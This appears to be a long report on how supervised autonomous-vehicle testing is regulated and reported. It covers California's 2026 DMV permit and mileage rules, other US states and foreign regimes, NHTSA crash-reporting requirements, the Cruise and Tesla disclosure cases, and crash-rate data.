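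Uber's argument is harder to make under the California DMV's 2026 definition, which counts a car as autonomous if it has an automated driving system and can drive without a person's control or monitoring. The definition also covers cars "capable or designed with the goal" of operating at Levels 3 to 5.

A company could argue that California's rules don't cover a car that can't yet drive unmonitored, because the adopted text refers to cars "capable" of driving without control or monitoring. The text proposed in the California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) applied "designed with the goal" directly to such driving, but the adopted text moved that phrase to the next sentence, which covers SAE levels. The DMV would probably win the argument, because its definition of an automated driving system includes hardware and software "designed to make" the car do all the driving, and because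 on the company's reading hardly any early prototype would need a permit.

The wording matters most to companies that describe a system as driver assistance while promising that it will one day need no driver. Tesla told the DMV in 2020 that the city-streets version of its Full Self-Driving feature was Level 2. Under the new definition, a system's need for supervision today doesn't by itself determine how it is classified. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' association, asked the DMV to rely on each manufacturer's own certification of its level, but the DMV kept the power to consider other evidence.

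If the DMV decided that a driving feature in customers' cars was designed for Level 3 automation or above, a testing permit would not allow the company to leave it switched on. Only the company's employees, contractors and authorized representatives may operate a test vehicle, and each safety driver needs their own permit. To let ordinary owners use the feature, the company would need a deployment permit, which comes at the end of the process.

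Labeling a system as driver assistance also has a drawback. California requires autonomous miles driven under a testing permit before it allows driverless testing, so miles that customers drive with a Level 2 feature don't count.

The rules don't specify whose goal counts. An ordinary lane-keeping feature is not designed to reach Level 3, even if its maker also runs a robotaxi programme. It is less clear how the rules apply when a company uses nearly the same software in its customers' cars and its robotaxis, and advertises the customers' version as a step towards the robotaxi.

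### The permit to test with a safety driver

A company applying for a drivered testing permit pays $3,600, which covers up to 10 cars and 20 safety drivers. Each additional batch of that size costs $50, so a permit for 100 cars and 200 drivers would cost $4,050. The company lists every car and the version of its driving software, and a representative signs the list under penalty of perjury. The permit lasts two years.

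The company must also show that it could pay $5 million in court judgments for deaths, injuries and property damage, through insurance, a surety bond or a certificate of self-insurance. The amount is the same whether the company tests five cars or 1,000.

The largest new requirement is a description of the safety case. The DMV lists 14 elements, ten of which apply to testing with a safety driver. They include changes to the base vehicle, tests of new hardware and software, maintenance, cybersecurity and incident handling. The company has to explain how its evidence supports the argument but doesn't have to send all the evidence. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026), which replies to public comments on the draft rules, explains that the full evidence may be "highly technical and voluminous".

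The DMV may ask outside experts to help review a safety case. It tells the applicant within ten business days whether any documents are missing, but sets no deadline for the review itself. When Tesla asked how the review would work and how long it would take, the DMV replied that it judges applications case by case. The law firm Covington points out that the DMV must approve a "sufficient" application but decides for itself what is sufficient.

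California now requires the kind of application that the NTSB wanted Arizona to require after the Tempe crash, and the state may use experts to review it. None of the application's 14 elements mentions the safety driver's attention. A company could cover it under operational safety or safety management, and a careful reviewer would ask about it, but the rules require neither.

The description can also go out of date. The DMV first proposed that companies submit a revised safety case within ten business days of any material change, but dropped the proposal after companies objected that nobody could tell which changes were material. A company with a drivered permit now files a description when it applies, when it renews, and whenever the DMV requests one. The left-turn release described earlier could therefore reach the whole test fleet without the DMV seeing a new safety argument.

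### The miles required before driverless testing

The drivered permit has no minimum mileage. The minimums apply when a company wants to remove the safety driver, and safety drivers must supervise all the miles in this table.

| Vehicle | Miles before a first driverless testing permit | Miles before expanding that permit |
|---|---|---|
| Light vehicles | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Low-speed vehicles (top speed 20 to 25 mph) | 10,000 | 10,000 |
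| Heavy goods vehicles (10,001 pounds or more) | 500,000, including 100,000 in California | 250,000, including 50,000 in California |

The company must drive these miles throughout the operational design domain in which it wants to run driverless vehicles. It must then cover the same distance without a driver before it can apply for commercial deployment. Covington puts the total at 100,000 miles for a light vehicle and a million for a heavy one.

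Seven kinds of change to a driverless permit require the mileage in the last column: a different SAE level, a new type of road, a new area, different days or hours, the removal of a restriction such as one on rain, a new vehicle model, and an increase of more than 15 miles per hour in top speed. For example, Nuro would need 25,000 miles with safety drivers to add a third county to its permit. It could raise its top speed from 45 to 60 miles per hour on the same kinds of road without those miles, but it would need them to go to 65.

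The seven changes do not include new software releases. This is convenient for developers, who may update their software every few weeks, but a release can change how a car drives far more than an extra hour of evening service does.

Ten cars averaging 20 miles per hour for eight hours a day would cover 50,000 miles in about a month. That distance provides little evidence about crashes. A system as good as Waymo's was in Phoenix, where safety drivers prevented about one contact every 226,000 miles, would have about an 80% chance of covering 50,000 miles without a safety driver having to prevent one. A system that needed such interventions four times as often would still have a 41% chance.

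Most of the companies that commented on the mileage rules disliked them. Kodiak, which develops self-driving trucks, called the thresholds arbitrary and potentially wasteful. Stack, another truck developer, thought them unfair to heavy vehicles. Tesla argued that a fixed number doesn't reflect how difficult the driving is, and Aurora wanted the DMV to rely on the safety case instead. But the trucking company Knight-Swift thought 500,000 miles was too few to compare a self-driving truck with one that has a driver.

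The California DMV kept its mileage requirements, basing the figure for light vehicles on data from companies that already had driverless permits and the figure for trucks on fleet mileage in other states. It said the required miles were a minimum that would produce data to check against a company's safety claims, and promised not to rely on mileage alone. This defence is reasonable because 50,000 miles can reveal frequent faults such as needless hard braking, though it can't show that serious crashes are rare. The DMV's approach also means that the permit decision rests mainly on the safety case, as Aurora wanted.

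The DMV agreed to let trucks log up to 400,000 of their first 500,000 test miles in other states, if the company supplies the same reports that California would require and the roads and conditions are comparable. Light vehicles get no such credit, although Tesla requested it. The miles that Nuro's safety drivers supervise in Houston therefore don't count towards a California permit.

### Restricting and suspending a permit

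The DMV can now impose measures short of suspension. It can reduce a company's fleet, operating area or hours, or exclude certain roads or weather. It can also require a safety driver or "support personnel" in the car under certain conditions.

Two episodes in 2023 show why these powers are useful. In August, after a run of incidents in San Francisco, the DMV asked GM's Cruise to halve its robotaxi fleet, and Cruise agreed. The DMV could now order such a cut. In October, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another driver had knocked into its path, and the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits but not its permit to test with safety drivers. Regulators tend to treat a return to safety drivers as the safe fallback, despite Koopman's "valley of degraded supervision".

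Zoox objected that a safety driver is no use in a vehicle with no steering wheel, and asked the DMV to apply this restriction only to cars that a person can drive. The adopted wording doesn't include that exception, but an attendant who can stop the car might qualify as support personnel.

The DMV normally has to give 15 days' written notice before it suspends or revokes a permit. It must act immediately if it finds an "imminent hazard", meaning that severe injury is substantially likely before anyone could finish an investigation. Waymo wanted a hearing within 10 to 15 days of an immediate order and a decision within five days after that. The adopted rules allow a company to demand a hearing but set no deadline for the DMV to hold it. A suspended fleet stays off the road until the company has explained how it fixed the problem.

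Since 1 July 2026, police officers who see an autonomous car break a traffic law have been able to issue the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance, which the manufacturer must forward to the California DMV within 72 hours. The DMV distinguishes these notices from citations in its statement of reasons, although its announcement describes the change as a power to cite companies. A notice can lead to an investigation or a restriction, but the testing rules don't attach a fine to it.

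Some residents wanted firmer triggers for DMV action, including a public hearing for any company with more than three accidents. The DMV rejected a fixed count as too rigid. Such a count would penalize large fleets for their size and treat a car hit from behind at a red light the same as one that ran over a pedestrian. The approach the DMV chose instead depends heavily on its willingness to act.

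### Disputes over trucks, costs and city streets

Until April 2026, California did not allow testing of autonomous vehicles weighing more than 10,000 pounds. The new rules allow heavy autonomous trucks on the roads, and much of the opposition came from people who wanted to keep a human aboard.

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, supported testing in phases but wanted a person in every autonomous commercial truck. It also wanted a "vision test" for the cars and a comparison with the safest human drivers rather than average ones. The DMV replied that requiring a human driver would not suit every vehicle, particularly those designed for full autonomy. It preferred to ask companies how they ensure safety instead of prescribing a design. It encouraged them to consult the safety-case standard UL 4600 but did not require it.

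The Teamsters, the union that represents many truck drivers, have pursued the same goal through the legislature. In 2023 and 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed bills requiring a trained person in heavy autonomous vehicles. The union's California branch has vowed legal action against the new rules, according to Covington. When Knight-Swift questioned the DMV's estimate of the effect on truck drivers, the DMV replied that it expected little initial impact, because few manufacturers were involved, and thought new jobs were likely at truck terminals. This reply covers only the early years, while the union is concerned about jobs if the technology works.

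Truck developers objected to a rule that bars driverless trucks from local roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, unless the road is on a direct route between places such as depots and warehouses. Gatik and Daimler saw no safety basis for the restriction, and Aurora warned that it could make emergency manoeuvres more dangerous. The DMV kept it, citing homes and schools, but no longer requires companies to list every route. The restriction doesn't apply while a safety driver is at the wheel.

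Waymo estimated that the draft rules would cost it tens of millions of dollars over two years, mostly because of new reporting duties. Zoox put the cost to the whole industry at more than $50 million. The DMV then dropped some of the reporting duties and kept the two-year permit term instead of cutting it to one year. It also gave companies 120 days to prepare for several of the new reports, though Waymo had wanted at least six months.

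San Francisco's transport agency, the SFMTA, thought the DMV had conceded too much. An earlier draft of the rules required a light that police and firefighters could read from outside the car, showing whether the system was on and whether the car would stay stopped. The final rules require only an indicator inside the cabin. The DMV said it wanted to match state law and avoid intruding on federal authority over vehicle design, but the city insisted that no law required removing the outside light. Cities have little power over testing. A company must tell local authorities which roads it will use and when before it starts driverless testing, but they cannot veto the tests, and testing with a safety driver requires no notice.

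### Texas and Arizona

A company can begin supervised testing in Texas without applying for a permit. A 2017 state law lets an automated vehicle use public roads if it can obey traffic law, carries a recording device and insurance, and meets federal standards. The same law bars cities from adding their own rules. The Uber, Nuro and Lucid programme therefore needs a state permit to test with safety drivers in the Bay Area but not in Houston.

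Texas tightened its rules for driverless vehicles in 2025 with Senate Bill 2807, which requires companies that carry passengers or freight commercially with no human driver to get authorization from the state DMV. Companies must certify that they meet the legal conditions and supply a plan for police and fire crews. The law sets no minimum mileage, but the state can restrict or withdraw an authorization if a vehicle endangers the public.

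Arizona's 2021 statute lets a licensed person supervise an automated car without a special permit. To run a car with no licensed person supervising it, the company must send the state a plan for dealing with the police and a statement that the car obeys traffic law and can stop safely if its system fails.

States with few permit requirements avoid delays and paperwork, and a permit application would not have stopped Vasquez, the safety driver in Uber's fatal 2018 crash in Arizona, from looking at her phone. But these states learn little about a test programme until something goes wrong.

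### Federal law

US federal law regulates vehicles more than road tests. Manufacturers themselves certify that their cars meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, and NHTSA doesn't approve cars in advance. The standards don't cover how well software drives. Uber didn't violate them when it switched off the Volvo's automatic emergency braking, because they didn't require that feature at the time.

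A production car with extra sensors normally still meets federal safety standards, so supervised testing rarely needs federal permission. Prototypes without a steering wheel or pedals may not meet the standards and may need an exemption. In 2015 Congress created a testing exemption for companies that already made certified vehicles, provided they agreed not to sell the test cars. Other companies can apply for a temporary exemption, which covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year. In 2025 NHTSA extended its exemption programme for research and demonstration vehicles, previously limited to imports, to vehicles built in the United States. Zoox received the first exemption under the expanded programme that August.

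In January 2026 a House subcommittee considered a draft bill, the SELF DRIVE Act, that would require manufacturers to prepare safety cases, going beyond today's voluntary self-assessments. It would also raise the exemption limit to 90,000 vehicles a year.

Federal law could also weaken California's rules. States may regulate drivers and traffic, but they generally can't set their own standards for equipment that a federal standard already covers. Covington thinks the requirements for a two-way voice device and a cabin indicator might conflict with NHTSA's authority. The rules on mileage, safety drivers and permits look more secure because they concern how companies use cars on the state's roads. Covington also reports that leading state and federal policymakers have promised to overturn the new rules.

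### Britain, Germany, China and Singapore

Britain allows supervised trials without a permit. Under the government's code of practice on trialling automated vehicles, a driver or operator, inside or outside the vehicle, must be ready and able to take control, the vehicle must be roadworthy, and the company must have insurance. The code also asks companies to write a safety case and publish a shortened version. The code is guidance, but a court could consider a company's failure to follow it.

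The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets stricter rules for finished products, which must drive at least as safely as a careful and competent human. The government plans to have the Act fully in force in 2027. In June 2025 it announced that the part allowing pilots of driverless passenger services would take effect early, in spring 2026. In London such a service also needs the consent of Transport for London, which gives the city a veto that San Francisco lacks.

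German law requires a testing permit from the Federal Motor Transport Authority. A reliable driver must supervise an automated car throughout the test. If the vehicle is meant to drive with nobody at the wheel, a technical supervisor must be on site. European Union law lets manufacturers run purpose-built prototypes in test programmes without the approval that a model needs before sale, so national authorities control most testing. The EU approves fully automated driving systems for sale, but limits them to 1,500 vehicles of each type a year.

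China's national rules, issued by three ministries in 2021, leave approval to cities and provinces. A company must first pass tests on a closed course and show that it has accident cover of at least 5 million yuan (about $700,000) per car. It may carry passengers or goods in demonstrations only after 240 hours or 1,000 kilometres of testing in the same area, with no traffic violations or at-fault crashes. By contrast, California has no minimum mileage for carrying passengers with a safety driver at the wheel.

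Singapore's rules date from 2017. The Land Transport Authority approves each trial, can limit its time and place, and requires insurance or a deposit of at least S$1.5 million. A vehicle must pass an assessment on a closed course before it enters traffic. The authority can intervene quickly, as it did in November 2026 when it told Grab to pause some testing after a near miss in Punggol.

California declined to test cars itself before issuing permits. The DMV argued that a driving test suits a human driver, while a safety case examines the whole system. A short test would miss rare failures, but it could catch a car that fails to stop for a pedestrian, and it would give officials one piece of evidence that the company had not produced.

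## What companies must report and what they withhold

Officials learn how tests are going mainly from the companies running them, and the public sees only part of what those companies file. Companies testing anywhere in the United States must report certain crashes to NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator. California also requires monthly reports on mileage, system failures and hard braking.

### One minor crash

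Suppose Ruth is supervising a test car in Mountain View on Thursday 10 September 2026. The car pulls out around a parked delivery van and leaves too little room. Ruth takes the wheel and steers away, but a second later the car's mirror clips the van's. Nobody is hurt, and the repair will cost $600.

Ruth's employer has to report the crash under the Standing General Order, which NHTSA first issued in 2021. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It applies to the companies listed in an attachment, including carmakers, software developers and fleet operators. Lucid and Nuro are both listed. When companies share responsibility for a car, one report is enough unless another company knows something materially different.

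NHTSA's order still applies to a car with a safety driver. The agency counts a prototype as an automated driving system if the finished version is intended to be one, so the argument Uber made in San Francisco in 2016 would fail under this definition.

Ruth's takeover doesn't exempt the crash either, because the order covers any crash in which the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it. Without that window, a company could leave out every crash in which the driver grabbed the wheel at the last moment. In Tempe, Uber's software switched off an instant before the impact.

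| Report on a supervised test in California | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious crash | A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, a tow-away, or a blow to a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | Five calendar days after the company learns of it | NHTSA and the California DMV |
| Minor crash | Damage likely to exceed $1,000; or less, if the test car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | 15th of the following month | NHTSA and the California DMV |
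| System failures | A safety driver takes over because of one | First business day on or after the 15th of the following month | California DMV |
| Mileage | Any month, even with no testing | First business day on or after the 15th of the following month | California DMV |
| Hard braking | The system brakes sharply on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more | 30th of the following month | California DMV |

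The company must report the crash by 15 October because its car hit the van, even though the $600 repair is below the $1,000 threshold. If the van had reversed into the test car and done the same damage, the company would not have to report it. The federal record therefore omits many minor collisions in which other drivers hit test cars.

If the mirror had also struck the delivery driver's arm, the company would have had until 15 September to report the crash. The time allowed for reporting starts when the company hears of the crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it has not verified the facts.

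The company fills in an online form with details such as the car's movement before the crash, the damage and the worst alleged injury, and adds a written narrative. It may claim confidentiality for three answers: the version of the automation, whether the car was inside its operational design domain, and the narrative. To withhold parts of the narrative, it must bracket those passages and send NHTSA a justification, which the agency can reject. NHTSA refuses to keep the other answers secret because, it says, the public can get most such information from police and crash databases.

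The company must send the complete report to the California DMV by the same deadline, including anything it withheld from the public federal version. The DMV can then ask for more, such as camera footage and the steering and braking commands the system issued. Each car must have a separate device that stores sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision in a form nobody can alter, and the company must keep the data for three years.

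That last rule covers collisions that happen "while the vehicle is operating in autonomous mode", and Ruth was steering when the mirrors touched. A literal reader could argue that the duty to keep the recording ended when she took the wheel, though a cautious company would keep it anyway. California did not include the federal 30-second window in this provision.

If a company reports that a test car clipped a van's mirror, the public sees one row in NHTSA's crash data. The row includes a few sentences describing the crash, unless the company has claimed confidentiality. It does not include the video or sensor recordings, which would show how much room the software estimated the car had.

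### What the federal order leaves out

The June 2025 amendment gives companies five days to report the most serious crashes and requires an update only when they learn something materially new. Under the earlier version, they had to report these crashes within one day and send an update after ten days, according to Buchalter's *NHTSAs Reporting Requirements re ADAS ADS Technologies* (2023). The extra time may improve first reports, since a company rarely understands a crash by the next day, but it also delays when NHTSA can send its own investigators.

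Some observers had expected the new administration to repeal the order, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. The order runs for three years from April 2025. California has written the June 2025 requirements into its own rules, which will apply even if NHTSA rescinds the order.

The order's biggest weakness as a measure of safety is that it collects crash reports but not miles driven. Nobody can tell from the federal data alone whether a company with 17 crashes drives badly or just drives a lot. *Waymo's Driverless Cars Crash Less than Humans* (Walford, 2026) reported that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, concluded in July 2026 that the federal monitoring system needs improvement.

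According to NHTSA's crash-data page, some companies also put crashes in the wrong category under earlier versions of the order, reporting Level 2 driver assistance as an automated driving system or the reverse. The category affects what a company has to report. For customers' cars with Level 2 assistance, the order covers only serious crashes, and a tow-away alone doesn't count as serious. If Ruth's car had been one of these, nobody would have had to report the broken mirrors.

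A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully faces civil penalties of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

### California's monthly reports

California's new regulations, including the crash-reporting rule, took effect on 28 April 2026. The other reporting duties began on 26 August, according to the California DMV's memo to permit holders, *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026).

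The mileage report gives the distance each car drove in autonomous mode, with and without a safety driver. The federal data don't include mileage, which is needed to calculate rates. The report covers only testing in California, so it excludes Nuro's miles in Houston, for example.

The failure report lists every takeover that a safety driver made in response to a system failure, with the time, the coordinates and the cause. The company has to describe each one plainly enough for a non-technical reader. It has to include a takeover even if its simulator predicts that the car would have been fine. This rule matters because simulations predicted that outcome for nearly every takeover in Waymo's Phoenix data.

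The rule is less clear about which takeovers count. It defines a system failure as a "malfunction" that prevents the system from driving reliably, and mentions situations in which its performance is "degraded or inhibited". A dead camera clearly qualifies. On the trip to Mountain View described earlier, the test car began to pull out into the path of an oncoming van, although every part was working. An engineer could call that a software malfunction or a bad decision by software that was running as designed. The second reading would exclude many of the errors that safety drivers are there to catch. The form's list of causes includes software issues and the actions of other road users, which suggests the DMV wants a broad reading.

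The company must file a braking report when the system slows the car by at least 3 metres per second, or about 7 miles per hour, while braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. That rate is between the comfortable stop and the emergency stop in Ruth's earlier example. The company reports what the system identified as the reason for braking, and one permitted answer is "no recognized object". These reports could therefore show how often cars brake for things that aren't there, a problem Zoox drivers have complained about in their cars.

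The rule on braking reports doesn't count braking by the safety driver, so the reports can't show when a car failed to brake. It also excludes roads with speed limits below 35 miles per hour, which include most residential streets.

By early December 2026 the companies should have filed mileage, failure and braking reports for both September and October. None of these figures appear to be public yet. The reporting rules set deadlines for companies to file reports but not for the DMV to publish them. The DMV's role in collecting data was one of three topics at a legislative hearing in June, according to a background paper from the California State Assembly (2026).

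### The reports that California abolished

The failure, mileage and braking reports replace the annual disengagement report, which California had required since 2014. In it, companies listed their autonomous miles and each time the technology failed or the safety driver had to take control immediately. Reporters and campaigners then ranked the companies by miles per disengagement.

The last of these reports covered the year to 30 November 2025, during which test cars drove more than 9 million miles in California. In the accompanying press release, *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), the California DMV said the reports were not designed for comparing companies. The department had given similar warnings for years. CollisionWeek's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders Reported Nearly 2 Million Test Miles* (2021) describes one from 2021, when the department also suspended one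 company's permit for failing to file.

People compared the companies anyway, since few other numbers were available. Hawkins, in *Everyone hates California's self-driving car reports*, called the reports a reminder of how little there was to measure progress by. The figures are hard to interpret. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group opposed to Uber's robotaxi plans, pointed out that Nuro drove 646 miles per disengagement in 2025, down from 2,044 in 2024. The software may have become worse, but Nuro may also have moved to harder streets, told its drivers to be more cautious, or changed its view of which takeovers it had to report. The new Lucid cars don't explain the drop, because autonomous testing with them began in December, after the reporting year ended.

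Each company decided for itself whether safety had required a takeover, so two companies could report different numbers for identical drives. Ranking companies by these numbers also gave them a reason to discourage takeovers. A safety driver who hesitates because each takeover hurts the company's score is more likely to miss a dangerous error.

Companies' reports also did not have to include miles driven in other states, on test tracks or under a deployment permit, or any testing below Level 3. Tesla has reported only 562 autonomous test miles in California since 2016, and none since 2019, according to Mexico Business News' *Tesla Posts Sixth Year of Zero CA Test Miles*. The new rules still exclude testing below Level 3, so Tesla can keep reporting zero miles as long as the only systems it tests in California are ones it classifies as driver assistance.

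Cruise and Waymo both questioned the value of the reports. In January 2020 Kyle Vogt, a co-founder of Cruise, said it was a myth that disengagements show whether a car is ready for commercial use. The following month Waymo said the metric offered no relevant insight into its system's abilities. Both companies had an interest in dismissing the metric, but the Phoenix data support them. So few of the takeovers prevented a contact that the total mostly measures something other than danger.

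The new reports are better in several ways. Monthly reports can show a change soon after a software release, and the numerical definition of a braking event leaves little to the company's judgement. But failure reports still depend on how the company reads an ambiguous definition, and they don't have to include the software version. Dividing the new mileage figures by the new failure counts would repeat the old mistake.

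### Voluntary safety self-assessments

For nearly a decade, NHTSA has encouraged companies to publish a Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment, which describes how they approach topics such as testing, cybersecurity and crash response. Motional's account of its simulation and shadow-mode testing comes from one of these documents.

Voluntary safety self-assessments are useful introductions to a company's methods, but Covington observes that companies have tended to submit high-level descriptions of their products. A company can leave out its failures or publish nothing. The NTSB has called on NHTSA to require and evaluate the assessments, and that recommendation is still open. California requires a safety case that covers some of the same subjects, and officials can ask questions about it.

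### Cruise's missing twenty feet

The most serious disclosure case so far involved a driverless Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, the car ran over a pedestrian and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

Cruise met California officials the next day. The DMV later said that the video Cruise played for it had ended at the first stop, while Cruise insisted that it had shown the whole recording. Cruise's written report to NHTSA that day under the Standing General Order left out the dragging. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the meeting with the DMV.

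The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because it concluded that the company had misrepresented safety information. The financial penalties came later and were small:

| Authority | Outcome | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides | Settlement, June 2024 | $112,500 |
| NHTSA | Consent order, September 2024, with extra reporting duties | $1.5 million |
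| US Department of Justice | Deferred prosecution agreement, November 2024 | $500,000 |

Cruise admitted in its agreement with the Justice Department that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. Quinn Emanuel had earlier blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that employees had set out to deceive officials. It also reported that the staff who played the video had meant to show it without commentary, but a bad internet connection interrupted it.

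Both accounts may be partly right, since the firm examined the meetings as well as the report. Either way, Cruise knew the most important fact about the crash and submitted an official form without it. The fines totaled about $2.1 million, a trivial amount for a subsidiary of General Motors. Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more, and it stopped its driverless operations across the country two days after the suspension. Regulators in a state that doesn't require permits couldn't threaten to suspend them.

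A supervised test car would have had a witness aboard, because the safety driver would know whether the car had dragged somebody. But the driver works for the company that files the report, and the order doesn't require the company to attach the driver's account.

### Tesla's redactions

Cruise left a fact out of its report, while Tesla gave NHTSA its crash narratives but withheld them from the public. After Tesla began robotaxi rides with safety monitors aboard in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, it marked every crash narrative as confidential business information. No other operator of automated driving systems redacted its narratives completely, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes*.

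In May 2026, Tesla made public the previously withheld narratives of all 17 crashes it had recorded. *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators* (2026), a TechCrunch report, found no clear reason for the change.

Most of the crash narratives were unremarkable. The average speed was 5.9 miles per hour, according to EVwire's *Full Tesla Robotaxi crashes Austin from July 2025 to March 2026*, and in several cases another vehicle ran into a stationary Tesla. Electrek judged that the automated system was not at fault in most of the crashes.

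The narratives also revealed that two of the cars had crashed while an employee was driving them remotely, as Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reported. A safety monitor was aboard both times. In one of the crashes, in July 2025, the car had trouble moving forward and crashed after a remote operator took control. The redacted rows did not show that remote driving, which is supposed to rescue stuck cars, had itself led to crashes, and it took about ten months for that to come out.

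Tesla has kept the narratives in its newer crash reports public, at least until September. It had filed four more reports by late July, according to Walford (2026) in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*. In one, a remote operator in Houston drove a Model Y onto a grassy slope and into a tree stump at 2 miles per hour. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces a September report from Dallas, in which a car with two riders aboard hit a pothole at about 29 miles per hour. One rider reportedly sought medical care afterward.

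The change covers the narratives, not everything Tesla tells the agency. In a letter dated 9 March, *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026), Tesla asked NHTSA to keep secret the material it had marked confidential in a submission on eight reported incidents. NHTSA had asked for that data separately, and confidentiality requests like this are routine.

### Trade secrets and public safety

Companies have good reasons to keep some of this information private. An account of why the software misjudged a gap could show a competitor how the software works. The operational design domain may reveal where a company plans to launch. Companies may also be franker with officials if they know the details will stay confidential. A crash count alone can make a careful company look reckless when other drivers caused most of the crashes.

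The argument for openness starts with the risk to people who did not agree to take part in a test, such as the owner of the delivery van. They can hardly judge whether the test was reasonable without knowing what happened. Independent researchers also need the narratives to work out who hit whom. Otherwise they must rely on the companies' own statistics. In June 2026 Senator Markey's office (2026) complained to NHTSA of "serious statistical problems" in Tesla's published safety figures.

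The trade-secret claim is weak for a basic account of a crash. A collision on a public street has witnesses, and every other operator published at least part of its narratives without obvious commercial harm. Tesla's reports, once public, mostly helped its case. They contained few technical details, but the 17 crashes were mostly trivial, so other narratives might contain more. The claim is stronger for sensor recordings, which show in detail what a system can and can't detect.

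NHTSA allows companies to claim the software version in their crash reports as confidential. A competitor could learn almost nothing from the version number alone, but outsiders could use it to see whether crashes cluster after an update.

In California, companies give the DMV a full report and a redacted version, with reasons for each redaction. The public can request the redacted version under the state's public records law. California doesn't limit redactions to three answers, as the federal rule does. A company could therefore try to withhold more from the state's public version than from the federal one, if it can show that the information is a trade secret. Texas and Arizona have no such state copy, so the federal entry is often all the public gets for testing there.

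## What the crash record shows about risk

A clipped mirror like Ruth's is close to a typical crash for a supervised test car. Most of the recorded crashes happened at low speed and did little damage, which is one reason Elaine Herzberg's death in Tempe stands out. The risk is hard to compare with that of ordinary driving, because few companies publish their mileage and human drivers don't report crashes the way companies must.

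### Crashes with a safety driver aboard

*Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, by NHTSA analyst Wiacek (2026), gives the clearest national count. It covers 1,437 light-vehicle crashes between July 2021 and June 2025 in which the automated driving system had been on within the previous 30 seconds. In 1,033 of them, the car had no safety driver. The other 404 involved cars with safety drivers, and in 272 of those the system was still on at impact. Cars with safety drivers accounted for 95% of the crashes in the second half of 2021 and about 10% in the first half of 2025, mostly because companies had put many more driverless cars on the road.

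In 156 of the 272 crashes, another vehicle rear-ended the test car, and no test car rear-ended another vehicle. Some of the 156 crashes may have followed needless braking, but only about 17% of the test cars were slowing down when they were hit, and roughly two thirds had already stopped.

The test car was more often the one that hit the other vehicle when the safety driver had deliberately switched the system off just before the crash. Wiacek's tables cover rear-end collisions, sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, and collisions while reversing. In these crashes, the test car hit the other vehicle in 2 of 205 cases with the system on and in 16 of 53 after a takeover. Safety drivers take over when the car is about to hit something, and sometimes they are too late. The takeover itself may have caused a few of the 16. Most of the cases in which a supervised car hit another vehicle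 are in the federal data only because of the order's 30-second window.

*Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* (Espeland, 2026) breaks down the 21 crashes in which a supervised car with its automation on drove forward into an object, a parked vehicle, an animal or a person. The percentages it gives work out to about seven crashes involving debris on the road, three involving a parked vehicle, three an animal and one a pedestrian.

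The injury data from San Francisco are better. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) examined 145 crashes there between December 2019 and November 2022, all involving test cars with safety drivers. The damage to the test car was minor in 114 and major in three. Somebody was hurt in 23 of the crashes, and 11 involved a pedestrian, cyclist or scooter rider. The injury count is probably too low, particularly for people outside the test car, because the companies' descriptions often mention only the people inside it.

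Crash data also omit people hurt without a collision, such as Waymo and Zoox test drivers injured when their cars braked or swerved suddenly. A car's ordinary behaviour may be as large a source of injury to the person at the wheel as its crashes.

Several companies can report the same crash, and NHTSA warns that the number of reports is "not a meaningful safety metric". In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) removed duplicates and cases that didn't qualify from 3,773 federal filings, leaving 2,450 separate incidents up to August 2026. The companies also write the crash descriptions. When Jang had a language model classify crashes from those descriptions alone, it recognized only 7 of the 26 crashes in which the recorded points of contact indicated that the self-driving car had hit the other vehicle.

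California's reports go back further but have similar gaps. Alam, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed 970 of them, dated up to March 2026, in *Collision Patterns and Reporting Blind Spots*. The reports nearly always gave the basic circumstances, but only about half of the detail on how the road users interacted.

### Crashes per mile

Only a few supervised fleets have both a crash count and a mileage figure.

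| Supervised fleet | Place and period | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Phoenix area, 2019 | 3.1 |
| Waymo | California, 2014–2019 | 15 |
| Cruise | California, 2014–2019 | 67 |
| Waymo, Cruise, Lyft and Zoox | San Francisco, December 2019 to November 2022 | 15.7 |
| Tesla, with safety monitors | Austin, June 2025 to mid-January 2026 | 17.5 |

The Phoenix rate comes from the 19 contacts that Schwall and colleagues recorded in 6.1 million miles with a safety driver. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) gives the rates for 2014 to 2019, when nearly all testing in California had a safety driver. The Tesla rate is based on a mileage estimate in Fortune (2026).

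Much of the spread in crash rates probably comes from the roads. Waymo's rate on the wide suburban streets around Phoenix was a fifth of its earlier rate in California, and Cruise tested mainly in dense parts of San Francisco. Because both the roads and the software differed, the table can't be used to rank the companies. A company can lower its crash rate by testing on easy streets in good weather, and readers couldn't tell that from the rate alone.

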